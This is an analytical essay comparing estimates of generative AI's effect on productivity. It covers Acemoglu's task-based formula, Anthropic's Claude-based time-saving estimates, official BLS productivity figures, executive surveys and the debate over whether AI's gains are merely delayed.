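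Acemoglu argued that even this estimate might be too high, because the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, whereas much of the remaining work depends on context and has no such measure.

Two years later, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks looks too low. Bick and colleagues found in 2026 that in 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers already used generative AI, although in most of those tasks fewer than half did. Workers use it for 6.3% of their hours, already above the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected by the mid-2030s. The two measures differ, since one counts hours and the other weights tasks by their value. People can also use a tool without saving anything.

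Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% cost saving per task has held up better, though it came from studies of call-centre agents and writing tasks that used early models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, reviewed newer field trials and evidence from the firms that use AI most, and chose values for mid-2026 that amount to a cost saving of 26% to 36%.

Whether AI has already delivered Acemoglu's ten-year gain depends on how one measures use. With 6.3% of hours, a 30% saving and his labour share, the formula gives a gain of 1.0%, more than he forecast for the whole decade. But Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026 and that people use it for 10% of the instances of those tasks. AI use would then cover 1.4% of all work, and the gain would be only 0.25% to 0.4%. They call the 14% conservative because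 it gives half weight to cases where Claude only assists, counts tasks with little use as zero and rests on data from late 2025.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, put different numbers into the same formula. They assumed that AI could affect 60% of the economy, that using it would be profitable in half of that share, and that the saving would be 40%, with a labour share of 57%. The product is 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times his.

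*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a larger gain of about 20% over ten years, by multiplying a 19.9% share of tasks by a 175.1% productivity gain and a 57% labour share. Two of its differences from Acemoglu's calculation have nothing to do with better AI. It omits his 23%, which amounts to assuming that firms will use AI wherever it can help. It also uses a productivity gain where he uses a cost saving. A saving cannot exceed 100%, and a worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time. Using the 64% time saving and including the 23% reduces the total to 1.7%, which is two and a half times Acemoglu's forecast.

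### Claude's estimates of its own savings

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) estimated the time saved from usage logs. Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They concluded that if the whole economy adopted the current models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double its growth rate since 2019 as Anthropic then measured it.

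Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, which is respectable given that Claude had only a title and a description. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The check covers only software tasks and how long they take, not whether anyone would have done them without Claude. For example, Claude estimated that some users developed a curriculum in 11 minutes that would have taken 4.5 hours, but a teacher who would otherwise have reused last year's curriculum didn't save that much time.

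People also bring Claude the jobs they expect it to do well, and the calculation applies the savings on those jobs to every instance of the same task across the economy. If lawyers paste in routine contracts and review difficult ones themselves, the logs contain only the routine ones.

The estimate also holds AI's abilities fixed for a decade, which will make it too low if models keep improving. Anthropic describes it as an exercise, not a prediction.

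### Where the gap comes from

| | Bick and colleagues | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | About 4% of hours in late 2024 | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | Roughly 11% of labour within ten years |
| Gain on that work | 33% more output per hour | 27% lower labour cost | 80% less time |
| Source of the gain | Workers' reports | Trials | Claude's estimates |
| Result | 1.1% in total | 0.66% over ten years | 1.8% a year |

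The 11% figure is an inference. A gain of 1.8% a year adds up to about 18% over a decade. Under Anthropic's method, a task that takes 80% less time counts as a gain of about 160%, so the tasks in question must make up about 11% of labour.

Anthropic's 1.8% refers to labour productivity. The matching figure for total factor productivity is about 1.1% a year, some sixteen times Acemoglu's. Anthropic's larger share of tasks explains a factor of about 2.4, and the labour share hardly matters. The remaining factor of six comes from the saving per task. Anthropic's 80% saving is about three times Acemoglu's 27%, and the way Anthropic converts time saved into output adds a further factor of about two.

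The conversion matters because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small savings. Suppose a task takes up 10 of every 100 working hours and AI cuts its time by 80%. If people want no more of that task than before, the same work takes 92 hours and output per hour rises by 9%. Anthropic's method assumes they want enough more of it to keep its share of total spending constant, which would raise output per hour by 17%. Korinek and colleagues assume a smaller increase in demand, which would give about 12%.

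Their paper, from Anthropic's own research institute, puts the gain per task at about a quarter of the figure in the November 2025 study. The 1.8% therefore rests on a much larger gain per task than Anthropic's economists now assume. Their three scenarios for 2030 put the cumulative gain in total factor productivity at 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4%, and they don't say how likely each one is.

Failed tasks lower the result further. According to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, allowing for the success rates that Anthropic published in January 2026 reduced the 1.8% to about 1.0%. The size of the correction should depend on how much time a failure wastes. For example, if a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, but a third of attempts fail and the user then has to do the whole task herself, the average time is 18 + 90/3 = 48 minutes. The saving is then 47%, not 80%, which in Anthropic's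 formula would cut the gain by about 60%, to 0.7% a year. Users who can tell in advance which tasks will fail would lose much less.

None of the three estimates measures what workers do with the time they save. The formula counts each saved hour as an extra hour of output, but workers may use part of it to work more slowly. Most Danish users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the time on other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. An estimate based on accurate survey data about time saved can therefore still overstate the productivity gain.

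### Costs and gains outside the calculation

Anthropic's estimate leaves out time spent outside the conversation, such as checking Claude's answer and finishing the work. If checking takes 15 minutes, the 90-minute task takes 33 minutes instead of 18, and the saving falls from 80% to 63%. The trials Anthropic cites for comparison found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. These trials usually count this time, though some also used weaker models.

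The time that chatbot use takes from other people is harder to count. Suppose a manager spends 20 minutes having a chatbot write a ten-page report that would have taken her an hour. Three colleagues then each need 15 minutes more than usual to understand it and correct its mistakes. She has saved 40 minutes, but the firm has lost five overall. A survey that asks users how much time they saved would count her 40 minutes but not her colleagues' 45. There is no reliable national figure for this kind of loss, sometimes called "workslop", but it does occur in some jobs. Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because their pupils used them, and software reviewers had far more code to review than before.

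AI's demand for resources also raises costs for people who may not use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, find that data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Together these effects were large enough to raise overall inflation.

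The formula also leaves out some benefits. It covers cheaper production of existing goods, but not better quality, new products, the consumer surplus from free chatbots or faster research. Korinek and colleagues add research to their model and find that it raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because new ideas accumulate slowly and laboratories still need physical work. They consider this a lower bound because their model omits some ways AI research could speed itself up.

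### What the official figures show

Unlike these calculations, national statistics include everybody's hours, even those colleagues spend on corrections. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947.

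Productivity growth has clearly picked up, but the figures are noisy. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the preliminary estimate for the same quarter, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first annual figure. BLS also revises its figures for past years. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds about 1% to the level of productivity, as much as Bick and colleagues attributed to AI in their first estimate.

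Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% before, which has left it about 5.5% higher than the old pace would have. If workers turned every hour they say they save into output, AI would account for about 2.2 points of this difference, or 40%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, puts AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a point, according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Half a point would be less than a tenth of the difference.

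The timing supports the lower figure, because ChatGPT came out three years into the period. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they still think large and lasting effects are likely later.

Productivity can also rise because firms run people and machines harder, or because workers have more equipment. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent gain to these two causes. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. It shows labour productivity up only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, against a headline rate of 1.8%. The 1.8% is an annualized rate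 for a single quarter, so his comparison exaggerates the contrast, though 0.2% is still low.

In July 2026 Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026. He made this calculation before the strong third quarter, which may change the result.

AI can also raise output without making any of its users more productive. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, and this investment counts towards GDP as they build them. For this reason, Furman thinks AI is still mainly a source of demand in the American economy.

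### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The American part is the same Atlanta Fed survey that found high AI adoption. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years.

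The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large fall of more than 5% to a large rise of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gives an average gain of 0.29%. That is about a quarter of the 1.1% estimated from workers' reports for a year earlier.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because sales per employee move by several per cent a year for many reasons, and few executives could detect a 1% gain from AI among those changes. If every firm that answered "no effect" had gained 1%, the average would be 1.2%. The executive survey is therefore good evidence against a large effect in most firms by early 2026, but weak evidence against a small one.

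The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.3%. Their past forecasts of their own sales and employment have been fairly accurate, which is a reason to take these forecasts seriously, though nobody has a track record of forecasting AI's effects. Even the American figure is less than half of what Anthropic's 1.8% a year would add up to over three years. Sixty percent of all the executives expected no effect.

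### Whether the gains are late

Optimists reply that a general-purpose technology takes years to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganize around it. A firm of 100 people might assign five to redesign its work around AI. While they do so, output falls by 5% and hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls. Two years later, with the same staff, the firm may produce 10% more than it did originally. Economists call this path a J-curve. Furman thinks that some firms are now in the early decline, that most have not yet used AI at scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain from it.

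Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that productivity gains from AI will appear only once companies stop using it to cut costs and start using it to build new things. The usual precedent is the computer. IBM's personal computer went on sale in 1981, and American productivity boomed in the late 1990s, growing about 3% a year. On the same timetable, AI's boom would start in the late 2030s, though people have adopted AI faster than they adopted computers.

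The argument is plausible, but it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure. One way to test it is to check whether firms are spending heavily on reorganization, training and equipment, as they should be in the dip of a J-curve. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption at the typical firm is shallow and mostly consists of buying subscriptions. Unlike earlier technologies, AI has not yet brought a clear rise in capital per worker, except at the companies that build data centres. Baslandze and colleagues still think the missing gains probably reflect revenue that arrives late. But a firm that has only bought chatbot licences has made little hidden investment that could pay off later.

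Frey's rival explanation is that the gains are permanently small because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. The software figures fit this explanation better than a delay, since extra code piled up waiting for human review. But they would also fit a delay if firms learn to reorganize code review.

Later data should help show which view is right. If reorganization is the cause, firms that adopted AI early should pull steadily ahead of similar firms that adopted late, and the share of time that users save per hour of use should rise as workplaces adapt. So far that share has stayed at about a third. British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but this may be because fast-growing firms adopt it more.

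Executives' forecasts are another way to test whether AI's gains are only delayed. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised the gain they expected from AI over the next three years from 1.5% to 1.9%. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If executives report in early 2029 that AI has done almost nothing for their firms and again expect large gains within three years, a delay will be much harder to believe.
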